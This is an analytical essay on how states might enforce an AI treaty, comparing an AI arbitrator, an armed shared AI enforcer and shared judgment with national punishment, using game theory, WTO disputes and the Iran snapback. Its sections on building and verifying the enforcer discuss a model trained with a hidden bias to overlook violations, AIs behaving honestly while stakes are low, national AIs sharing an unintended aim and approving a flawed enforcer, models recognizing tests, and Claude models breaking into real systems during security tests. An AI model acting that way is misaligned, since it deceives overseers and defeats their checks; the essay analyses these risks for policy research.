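Some agreements may not need an enforcer with weapons. Leskelä distinguishes a central power that punishes violations from an arbitrator that only checks beforehand whether a party means to keep its promise. She focuses on the arbitrator, which would probably have no other goals and would have vastly more computing power than the AIs it examined. If several AIs of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. AIs that disagreed about what the law should be might still accept it, because it would only help them make promises they had chosen to make.

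Leskelä's doubts about whether AIs could read one another also apply to the arbitrator, so she expects it to rely partly on an AI's history and on small inconsistencies in its behavior. The arbitrator would also be expensive, since it would have to keep growing as the AIs it monitored grew, and the gains from better commitments would have to cover that cost. She suggests that the parties might need it mainly during an unstable early period, until they had made most of the commitments worth making.

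An arbitrator suits AIs better than governments. A government can promise sincerely and pass any inspection, then lose the next election to a party that may not keep the promise. This is the commitment problem again. If states had already handed compliance to software, such as a program that allocates computing power in each national data center, an arbitrator could examine the program instead of the government. But it could not stop a government from replacing the program a year later. Preventing that requires a penalty, so for states the case for a shared enforcer depends on its being able to punish.

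### How states might build one

The outlines of a procedure are clear enough to ask what each step would require.

The members would begin by agreeing on the chips, data and code. They would then train the AI together in a facility they could all watch, and keep records so that any member could repeat part of the run and compare the results. This works only if no member can hide a behavior in the model that the others would miss, such as overlooking violations at sites whose records contain a certain phrase. Leskelä relies on similarly able builders watching one another, and this safeguard weakens if one side understands training much better than the other. The members would also have to show rivals their best methods. Otherwise the enforcer might be weaker than their national systems, when it has to stay stronger than its members to punish them.

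Each member would then send its own experts to inspect the result. AI companies have made a modest start on inspections that rivals share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and all four companies took part. Sharing the evidence is harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR about much of what it found. China would be unlikely to trust American inspectors about a system that could punish China, so each member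 would need to see the evidence itself, including material that could help it build better AI.

Inspectors would also need access that nobody could withdraw. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

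Full access would still not guarantee that inspectors found everything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is encouraging, but Anthropic was searching its own records for past incidents, while treaty inspectors would be trying to predict what a system will do years later, in a crisis.

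Once satisfied, the members would have to keep anyone from altering or copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. They could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves. With five members, requiring any four to unlock the weights would prevent a single state from changing the enforcer or blocking a repair. With two members, no rule prevents both. If either state can unlock the weights alone, it can capture the enforcer, and if both must agree, either can block the repair of a fault that favors it. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore need other key-holders whom both trust, which brings back Dai's missing third party. The computers would also have to be somewhere no host government could seize them. A state that stole a copy of the weights could privately test thousands of ways of cheating until it found one that the enforcer overlooks.

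The members would also write a mandate listing what the enforcer may punish, what evidence it needs and how severe each penalty may be. For the mandate to bind the enforcer, the AI would have to apply the text as the members understood it, even in cases they never discussed. Somebody would still have to settle disputes about the text and amend it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, considers a related case, a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought thinks the most obvious approach would give the project's governing board the last word wherever the AI's constitution was unclear, so whoever controlled the board would control the AI. It favors giving each country in a joint project a fixed, weighted share of the votes. The weighting would keep small states from having outsized influence, and because the shares were fixed, no country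 could gain power by multiplying its population, including its digital citizens. Forethought would also offer outsiders benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or attack.

Some of Forethought's advice fits a treaty enforcer badly. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, which would leave out China, but a treaty meant to restrain both great powers needs both as members. Forethought also recommends a temporary first charter with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, as the satellite organization Intelsat had. But a fixed end date would weaken deterrence, as it would in any treaty. The old mandate would therefore have to stay in force until the members agreed on a new one, which would give a veto to any member that preferred the old one.

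Members would hand over force last, and could do so in stages. The enforcer might first control export licenses, so it could suspend chip deliveries. After some years without serious mistakes, it could receive tools for disabling data centers, and only much later, if ever, weapons. Each member's transfer would take effect only when the others made theirs, as in the remedy for merging AIs. Small steps reduce the temptation to hold back. If B would gain 20 by keeping its forces while everybody else disarmed at once, it would gain about 2 by holding back at any one of ten equal steps. By the last few steps, the enforcer would also have enough force to punish a member that stopped.

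Giving the enforcer power in stages helps only if good conduct with a little power predicts good conduct with a lot. It may not, because, as Leskelä argues, when stakes rise over time, an agent that plans far ahead will usually prefer to be honest while they are low, whatever it would do once they are high. Each transfer of power is also harder to reverse than the last. Eventually the members together could no longer overrule the enforcer, and their only evidence of how it would behave after that point would come from the years when they still could.

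### What anyone can establish about a powerful AI

Each of these steps requires the members to know how the finished system will behave, which nobody can yet establish for a powerful AI. This is the main objection to a shared enforcer, and the evidence for it comes from companies that have tried to assess their own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examined the danger from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that pervaded a model's behavior, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment confined to particular situations. It also said it could be wrong if models recognize tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

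In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

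The most reassuring part of that verdict was the coding assistant's limited ability, which makes it less dangerous if it is misaligned. That reassurance would not apply to a treaty enforcer, because the members would deliberately give it the means to do great harm. They would have to depend on its alignment and on their safeguards, and the reviewers found Anthropic's arguments about alignment and safeguards less convincing.

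Limits on what AI systems can do are becoming harder to confirm. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on what the model could do, though the results were consistent with the existing trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

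Current models behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most of them pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. An enforcer, however, would spend most of its time watching data centers that comply, and its most important decisions would come in rare crises unlike anything in its training. RohanS (2026) raises a similar worry about AI in general in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* RohanS is about 90 percent confident that today's AIs do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but believes that even if this stays true, misbehavior on the few remaining inputs would leave a risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, and thought AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals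 were the greater danger. Whoever is right about AI in general, good behavior on ordinary days is weak evidence of how an enforcer would act in a crisis, and it might make its worst possible error in the first one it faces.

### How much checking is enough

Advocates reply that states have never had perfect verification and have signed useful treaties anyway. An agreement only has to be better than what would happen without it. A government that expects a war, or expects to be helplessly outgunned within months, might reasonably accept an enforcer it only partly trusts. Experts can also inspect an AI's weights and rerun it on the same case, which they cannot do with a foreign ministry.

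The running example gives an idea of how much trust would be enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every period is worth 30 in total. Let r be the probability that the enforcer proves unreliable, C the total value left to a member if it does, and W the value of the member's best alternative. For simplicity, suppose that the enforcer either fails at the start or never fails, and that running it costs nothing. Joining is at least as good as the alternative when

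(1 − r) × 30 + r × C ≥ W, and so r ≤ (30 − W)/(30 − C).

W is 10 if the alternative is a permanent race, and 27 if it is a working retaliation pact in which each state spends 0.3 per period on its forces. The table gives the highest probability of failure that a member should accept.

| What failure leaves a member with | Alternative is a permanent race | Alternative is a working retaliation pact |
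|---|---|---|
| Nothing (C = 0) | 67% | 10% |
| A catastrophe (C = −100) | 15% | 2.3% |

The reply is therefore correct within limits. A government that is sure it would otherwise face a ruinous race could rationally accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid it. But if a retaliation pact would work, the tolerable risk falls to about 2 percent, and the main argument for the shared enforcer is then lower spending on forces.

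Governments would also need a rough idea of r, and METR's review suggests that nobody could give them one. If experts cannot say whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent, governments cannot use the calculation to decide, because it favors joining at 1 percent and refusing at 20 percent, even when the alternative is a race. A leader losing the race will be tempted to believe the lower figure. The risk also builds up over time. A 1 percent chance of failure each year amounts to about 40 percent over fifty years, and advocates want the enforcer to last much longer than that.

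Advocates expect much better AIs to do most of the checking, by examining each other's weights and training the enforcer together. That might eventually work, but each government would first have to know that its own AI reported honestly. If the American and Chinese systems shared an aim that neither government intended, they could approve an enforcer that served it. Armies increasingly depend on AI, but that doesn't prove it is trustworthy, because people often depend on systems they have no good way to check.

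The members could make failure less harmful by limiting the enforcer's powers. If the worst it could do was hold up chip deliveries for a few months, they could tolerate a substantial chance of error, and existing inspection methods might be good enough. But they would have to keep their own forces for anything more serious, and so lose most of the savings that made a shared enforcer attractive.

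## The case for shared judgment with punishment left to states

If treaty members have to keep their own forces anyway, they could share only the judging. Under divided enforcement, a common body publishes a finding on the suspicious data center, and the members then suspend chip deliveries, raise tariffs or take other measures the treaty allows.

Supporters of this design want to end the conflicting verdicts of a retaliation pact without creating anything as powerful as a shared enforcer. If one member captures a body that can only publish findings, the others get wrong verdicts, which they can ignore.

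A government therefore needs to trust the common body much less. Suppose full cooperation at no cost is worth 30 to a member, as before, and separate retaliation with its quarrels is worth 24. A reliable judge ends the quarrels and raises the value to 27, which is still below 30 because members pay for their own forces. An unreliable judge makes the quarrels worse and lowers the value to 20. If r is the probability that the judge is unreliable, joining is worthwhile as long as (1 − r) × 27 + r × 20 ≥ 24, which allows r to be as high as 43 percent. The limit was about 2 percent for an enforcer whose failure would be catastrophic, when the alternative was a working retaliation pact. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two limits reflects how much less damage a bad judge can do.

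The obvious objection is that governments can ignore a good judge too.

### Punishing on private suspicion

The best argument that a judge who cannot use force still helps comes from research on trade agreements. In *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Park (2011) asked what the World Trade Organization (WTO) adds to these agreements, given that it cannot coerce anyone. Park (2009), a working paper of the same title, describes the model at length.

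Two countries of equal size trade with each other in every period. Each can protect its producers with a tariff, which everyone sees, or with barriers the other country cannot see, such as informal subsidies. Each gains from somewhat more protection of its own but loses more from the other's. Without an agreement, both choose a high level of protection, h, though both would be better off at some lower level, l.

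A country can only guess at its partner's hidden trade barriers from its own trade results, which also depend on random shocks, so a bad year suggests cheating without proving it. The signal is also private, since the partner doesn't know what the first country saw. A government that picks up odd power readings from a rival's data center is in much the same position.

Park first considers a case without the WTO. Each country keeps its protection at l until its own signal is bad enough, then punishes the other by raising its public tariff to h. In the tariff war that follows, both countries keep their tariffs at h for a number of periods before returning to cooperation. Park calls this a private trigger strategy.

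It is hard to get a country to act honestly on its signal. It sees a bad year only after the year is over, and what it saw doesn't change what its partner does next. So it faces the same calculation after a good year as after a bad one. If it raises its tariff, it gains for one period, while it is the only one with a tariff, and then loses from the tariff war. It will claim a violation every time if the gain is bigger and never punish if the loss is bigger, so it follows its signal only when the two are equal.

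Call the gain G, the loss in each period of the tariff war D, and the length of the war n. The condition is

G = D(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

Suppose G is 1, D is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Length of the tariff war | Cost of the war to the accuser | Net gain from starting it | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.45 | 0.55 | Always claims a violation |
| 2 periods | 0.855 | 0.145 | Always claims a violation |
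| 3 periods | 1.22 | −0.22 | Never punishes |

The right length for the tariff war is between two and three periods. In Park's model, countries reach it on average with a public lottery, which here would extend a two-period war by one period with a probability of about 40 percent. If both countries start a punishment at once, the war has to do twice as much harm, because otherwise a country could cheat and then accuse the other to get a lighter penalty. Real governments don't run lotteries over tariff wars, but the constraint behind the lottery is serious. The countries cannot fit the punishment to the offense, because only one length keeps the accusers honest.

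The countries must also be unwilling to hide barriers in the first place. Let m be what a country gains now from a slightly higher hidden barrier. Cooperation at l holds when that gain just balances the added risk of punishment:

m = δ × P′ × (1 − P) × (S + W).

P is the chance that the partner starts a punishment even though the country kept to l, and P′ is how fast that chance rises as the hidden barrier goes up. 1 − P is the chance that no punishment has already begun. S is the loss from facing the partner's tariff alone for one period, and W is the loss from the war that follows. Under private triggers, the honesty condition requires W to equal G.

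Park shows that private triggers can sustain some cooperation if the signal becomes more sensitive as hidden barriers grow, and if some level of protection below h satisfies the equation. Even then, the countries should tolerate a little cheating, because eliminating the last hidden barriers gains them almost nothing and requires a more sensitive trigger, which starts more tariff wars over false alarms.

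Private triggers can fail altogether when the countries differ greatly in size or when the accused can retaliate quickly. A small country cannot move world prices with a tariff, so it gains nothing by imposing one and would not find punishing worthwhile however short the war. If the accused can answer a new tariff almost at once, the accuser never gets its period of advantage, so G disappears and nobody is willing to punish.

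The result about speed weakens the case for the retaliation pact. Automation that lets a state answer a violation sooner also lets the accused hit back sooner, and in Park's model that removes the reason to punish. Software could punish anyway, since it applies its rule without weighing gains and losses, but the government that writes the rule and tunes the detector can weigh them. It can set the detector to report too many violations when it would gain from punishing, or to miss most of them when it would lose. Rivals could prevent this by auditing one another's detectors, but they would then share a reading of the evidence, which is most of what divided enforcement requires.

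### Punishing on a public finding

Park then adds a third party, the WTO, which sees the same imperfect signals as the two countries and interprets them no better. It has no stake in the outcome, so it reports honestly and tells a country when to raise its tariff. The length of the war no longer has to be chosen to keep accusers honest, so W can be anything from zero to the cost of a war that never ends. The equation for hidden barriers is otherwise unchanged.

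A country still has to be willing to act on the finding. If it ignores the WTO, both countries fall back on private triggers or a permanent tariff war, which a sufficiently patient country would rather avoid. The third party therefore doesn't need the power to force compliance. Countries follow its findings, and keep the treaty, because they would lose more later if they didn't.

Being able to choose W helps because countries with imperfect signals sometimes punish a partner that did nothing wrong. When the signals are fairly accurate, the mildest choice is best. The injured country imposes its tariff for one period, the accused doesn't respond, and cooperation resumes. Private triggers can't work this way, because every country would claim to be injured. Since mistaken punishments now do little harm, countries can use a more sensitive trigger. In Park's numerical comparison, countries with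 a third party punished more often than those without one and kept their hidden barriers lower.

The mildest punishment is best if the chance of a punishment after a period of cooperation is below a critical value, which is 25 percent at a discount factor of 0.5 and, by Park's formula, about 13 percent at 0.9. When signals are very poor, the countries do best to threaten a permanent tariff war, and the third party adds almost nothing. A third-party judge is therefore most useful where the evidence is decent but each side keeps its reading secret. A cap on computing power fits that description much better than a rule about how a model may behave.

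Some of Park's assumptions fit an AI treaty poorly. In the model, the third party has all the evidence, but a real intelligence service might withhold its best material to protect a source. A tariff also benefits the country that imposes it, whereas stopping chip sales costs the seller money, so a state might hesitate to punish even after a clear finding. The treaty could instead let the injured state exceed the cap for a limited time, by as much as the violator did. That would benefit the punisher, as a tariff does, but it would also allow more of the training the treaty was meant to prevent.

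### A trade court without judges

The WTO's procedure works much like the model. A government that thinks another has broken the rules must first ask for consultations. If they fail, a panel of experts rules on the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. If the losing government doesn't comply, the complainant can retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. It needs the membership's permission, which it gets unless every member objects, including the complainant itself. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the harm done. Most disputes never reach retaliation. As of July 2005, only 130 of nearly 332 cases had gone through the full panel process, according to WTO figures quoted by Park.

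The limit on retaliation has two possible justifications. In Park's model, mild punishment reduces the harm from mistakes. The legal scholars Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes, whom Park quotes, think the limit lets governments break a rule when they gain more from doing so than others lose. That is reasonable in trade, where a government under pressure from its farmers can break a promise and accept the penalty. It would be a poor principle for a treaty on dangerous AI, because a rich state could treat the penalty as a fee for a forbidden training run. Such a treaty would have to set the limit well above what the violation is worth. Limited retaliation also does little for small countries, as Antigua discovered after winning a case against the United States.

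The permission rule makes it almost impossible to block a punishment, but appointing the judges requires every member's consent. The United States, which accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, refused to approve new judges, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three it needs to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal, and because the body cannot hear the appeal, the ruling never becomes binding and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in this way in 2022 after losing to the European Union over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports.

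In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. A year later the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate without the WTO's permission when an opponent blocks a case by filing an appeal that nobody can hear, which is a step back toward private triggers. World trade did not collapse, and panels still rule on disputes, so a treaty can survive the loss of its appeals court for some time. An AI treaty could avoid such a loss by keeping judges in office until the members agree on successors.

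### Iran and the limits of an automatic trigger

The United Nations has already tried something close to an automatic sanction. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore allowed a party to the deal to notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Because any permanent member could veto continued relief, no country could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* notes that this "snapback" was unique to the resolution.

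Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19, the Security Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favor, nine members voted against, and two abstained (Mishra, 2025, UN News). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same margin, according to *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (Massoud, 2025). In the view of the three European governments, the sanctions came back into force on September 28, including bans on uranium enrichment and missile development.

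The trigger had worked as its designers intended. But Russia, China and Iran wrote to the Council that the European notice was legally flawed and therefore void. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) explains that, in their view, no sanctions had returned and Resolution 2231 expired in October. Iran also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to invoke the deal when the United States withdrew from it in 2018. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that European governments said they would apply the sanctions, while Russia and China said they would go on trading. They repeated their rejection at a Council meeting that December.

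The dispute then spread to monitoring. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear programs, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. A day later Russia and China were opposing a push to reactivate the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On September 17 they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor compliance, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The reversed veto had applied to the return of the sanctions, but extending the experts' mandate took an ordinary resolution. In 2024 Russia had used its veto to end a similar panel on North Korea, which had documented Russia's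 own violations, according to Kenyon (2026) in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*.

If only some states punish a violator, the penalty may be too small to deter it. In the running example, deterrence required a loss of at least 0.22 per period. If a full embargo would impose a loss of 0.5, but the states responsible for 60 percent of that loss refuse to take part, the penalty falls to 0.2, below the 0.22 needed. The actual penalty would probably be even smaller, because the violator would shift its trade toward the states that refused.

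Supporters of divided enforcement can fairly object that the snapback was never shared judgment. Three governments with interests of their own made the accusation, and the resolution did not require a neutral body to confirm it first. In Park's terms, the snapback turned a private signal into a public order. A finding by independent inspectors might have been harder to dismiss. But in September 2026, Russia and China held to their position even after the IAEA's board had voted. That board consists of governments, so its vote was not quite a test of a neutral judge either.

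Software could have declared the sanctions restored within a second of a violation, but Russian and Chinese companies could still have traded with Iran. For punishment to be automatic, each state would have to connect its own customs offices, banks and exporters to the common finding, and a government that rejected the finding could disconnect them. Automation might still help a little, because officials sometimes fail to punish when they are slow or distracted, and a punishment that starts by default would then go ahead.

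### When the accused has a vote

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the most detailed draft of an AI treaty along these lines. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit slightly below what models near the state of the art needed in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States must move AI chips into declared facilities, except for groups of chips worth less than about $500,000 at 2025 prices.

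A Coalition Technical Body collects declarations, inspection results and whistleblower tips. An Executive Council oversees it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and each government also runs its own verification. Any member of the treaty can raise a concern about another. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Council can then order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

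Article XII allows a state with "credible evidence" of forbidden development to act by itself, without a finding. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and similar measures first, but it may resort to sabotage, seizing chips or bombing a data center. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's conditions, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

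This arrangement would work as intended against most countries. If a third state hid a large cluster of chips, the technical body would assemble the evidence, the United States and China would agree on a finding, and both would then apply pressure. A split like the one over Iran is much less likely, because the great powers have to agree before there is a verdict. Smaller members might resent a court on which they have no seat, but they would have little reason to doubt that it would act.

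The draft works far less well when one of the two great powers is the suspect. The Council decides by consensus, so it cannot find that China broke the treaty, or order an inspection in China, unless China agrees. The United States has the same protection. If the United States then bombed a Chinese data center under Article XII, the Council would have to decide whether the strike was justified, and the United States would have a vote on that too. China's promise not to retaliate covers only strikes that meet the conditions, and China would say that this one did not. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, suggests that the Council could serve as a neutral arbitrator. It could do so between two smaller members, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the Council consists only of the two parties to the dispute.

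For the two states that matter most, then, the draft is close to a retaliation pact. The common body can deadlock, and each state may attack on its own suspicion. The draft does keep one advantage of shared judgment, because both governments see the same declarations and inspection reports and so are less likely to misread each other. Scher and colleagues, who are aware of some of these problems, argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. They also chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting, but a government that expects its opponent to block the ruling has no reason to wait.

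A different voting rule would not be enough while the Council has two members. If a finding needs both votes, the accused can block it. If it stands unless both reject it, as with permission to retaliate at the WTO, the accuser can convict alone, which was also the problem with the snapback. But the draft includes a possible third party, the technical body. The Council could let it make the finding, which would stand unless both governments voted to overturn it. This would be much closer to the judge in Park's model. The technical body's director would also have to stay in office until both governments agreed on a replacement, since otherwise either could leave the post empty, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. Each government would be accepting that an official it helped appoint could rule against it. Neither has shown any sign of being ready for that, though it is a much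 smaller concession than arming a shared enforcer.

### A common computing body that states can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which an individual proposed on an online forum in 2026, grew out of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It gives the common body much more power but also gives members ways to stop it. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few facilities, develop safe AI there and monitor how members use it. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and in the worst case to computing power in general. Heavier penalties would need the support of more members.

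A minority of the members could also shut down computing facilities remotely. The proposal suggests requiring about 30 percent of members but allows that the figure could be higher. As a last resort, a single member state could attack a facility with missiles. The facilities would be far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

This design is a shared enforcer with national overrides, because the organization punishes members by cutting them off. It deals with the problem that undermined the sanctions on Iran, which was that Russia and China could keep trading with Iran because each controlled its own companies. If the switch worked, a member that disagreed with a shutdown could not keep the machines running for a friendly state. If somebody captured the organization, the members could turn off the computers without its help.

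But the computers have to be in some country. The host could seize the building and try to remove the switches, or replace the chips with its own once it could make them. Under the proposal, other states could then bomb the site, so in the hardest case it relies on the same threat as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Until such a strike, whoever controlled the organization would control most of the world's advanced computing power, so capturing it would be far more tempting than capturing a body that only publishes findings. An attacker who gained control of the switches could also do enormous damage without capturing anything else.

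Building such an organization would take more trust than the great powers have in each other. The proposal takes the European Coal and Steel Community as its model. In 1950 France proposed putting its coal and steel industries and West Germany's under a common authority, and the institutions were at work about two years later. That was fast, but West Germany was still under Allied occupation when it signed, and the United States guaranteed the region's security. No outside power could play that part between the United States and China. The proposal leaves open whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

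The overrides also give up the main benefit of shared judgment, because members can use the switch or the missiles without any finding of a violation. A low voting threshold makes it hard for a violator's friends to protect it, but it also lets a mistaken or hostile minority shut down a member that has done nothing wrong. The designers could require a published finding first, but a captured organization could then protect itself by not publishing one, and the switch exists largely for that case. To avoid this conflict, they could give the fact-finding to a separate body that controls no computers, and let its findings authorize members to act against the organization as well as against one another.

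## Whether the threatened punishment would be carried out

Punishing a violation also harms the punisher. Stopping chip deliveries loses sales, a cyberattack risks another in return, and abandoning the cap restarts a race that both sides wanted to avoid. By the time anyone finds a violation, the threat has failed to prevent it. The threat deters B only if B expects A to carry it out anyway.

Game theorists test whether threats are credible by checking for subgame perfection. A set of plans passes if, at every point the game could reach, including after a violation, no party could gain by departing from its own plan while the others keep to theirs. A permanent return to the race passes, because neither state gains by complying alone. Suppose A instead threatens to suspend chip deliveries, which would lower its own payoff by 0.5 through lost sales. On its own this threat fails, because once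 B has cheated, A is better off by 0.5 if it does nothing. The threat passes if the treaty would collapse whenever A failed to punish. At a discount factor of 0.9, the collapse would lower A's payoff by 2 in every later period, a discounted total of 18, so A would rather lose the 0.5. The threat is then credible only if the states would really let the treaty collapse.

### The temptation to forgive

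Suppose B has cheated and the treaty now prescribes racing forever. Racing is worth 10 to each state, and returning to the cap is worth 30. A's foreign minister can propose that they overlook the violation, and each state gains 20 by agreeing. If B expects this forgiveness before it cheats, cheating is worth 32 to it (5 now and 3 in every later period), while complying is worth 30. So B cheats, and nothing stops it from doing the same next year.

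Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore proposed a stricter test. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and never prescribes a future when both parties would prefer another future in the same agreement. The permanent race fails this test because both parties would prefer the future in which they both comply, which the agreement also contains.

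Cooperation can still survive if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose the treaty requires B to do penance after cheating. For one period B complies while A violates, and then both return to the cap. A gets 5 during the penance instead of the 3 it would get by forgiving, so it prefers not to forgive. B gets 0. If B refuses and violates as well, it gets 1 and the penance starts again in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.9, serving the penance is worth 27 to B and refusing for one period is worth 25.3, so B serves it. Cheating is then worth 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from complying. One period of penance deters any state with a discount factor of at least two-thirds.

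Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) disproved this with punishments that reward the punisher. In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), Günther found and repaired a faulty step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem, and their sufficient conditions still hold.

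In other games, the possibility of renegotiation rules out more agreements. Farrell and Maskin studied two firms that agree to keep prices high, though either can undercut the other. An agreement that maximizes their joint profit survives only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of it. In a variant of rock, paper, scissors, renegotiation rules out every improvement on the result of playing just once. A treaty's designers would therefore need a penalty that hurts the violator and leaves the punisher no worse off.

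Literal penance would be a poor choice for dangerous technology, since A would train forbidden models while B did not. A better penalty might be for B to give A some of its chips, which A could use within the cap. But an accuser who gains from punishment has a reason to invent violations, as in Park's model of trade disputes, so this penalty needs an independent judge. It also depends on B's cooperation. If B rejects the verdict, it will not deliver the chips, and A will be left with penalties that also harm A.

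### What it costs to remove the choice

Automation deals with the temptation to forgive by taking the decision away from the people who would feel it. In the running example, suppose B expects A to punish cheating with probability p and otherwise to forgive it completely. Cheating gains B 2 immediately. A permanent penalty of x per period, starting one period later, lowers the present value of B's payoffs by 9x at a discount factor of 0.9. The threat deters B if 9x × p is at least 2, so the more certain the punishment, the smaller the penalty can be.

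| Permanent penalty per period | Total loss to the violator | Lowest chance of punishment that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (collapse of the cap) | 18 | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 89% |

A threat to end the whole treaty deters B even if B thinks A will probably back down, but a small tariff deters B only if B is nearly sure A will impose it. Automation therefore adds the most deterrence to mild penalties, where its speed also helps most. Automating the collapse of the treaty adds little deterrence and commits A to losing 18 even if the violation was the work of one disobedient laboratory.

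Governments could reduce this loss by making the commitment temporary. If their systems abandoned the cap for two periods and then let both governments agree to restore it, each government would lose 3.42. That is still more than B's gain of 2, but less than the 18 A would otherwise lose. However, the lock has to hold during those two periods, and in a retaliation pact each government can switch off its own system, which also lets it forgive. Even a perfect lock covers only what the software controls, so A could keep its chip embargo running and quietly let a third country resell the chips to B.

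The doomsday machine, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), is the extreme case of a threat that nobody can withdraw. A computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth would set them off by itself if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it (*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, Air Force Magazine, 2014). Kahn, who did not want the machine built, described it to show the absurdity of the prevailing view that any nuclear war would be total and automatic.

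Herman Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable, according to a paper from the Hudson Institute, which he helped found. A Doomsday Machine that retaliated automatically would have been as frightening and inexorable as a deterrent can be, but nobody could have controlled it. A failure, Kahn wrote in a passage collected in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." He also objected to giving the decision back to people, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. The same objection applies to a shared enforcer with weapons, because the states sharing it would have to decide which few people could stop it.

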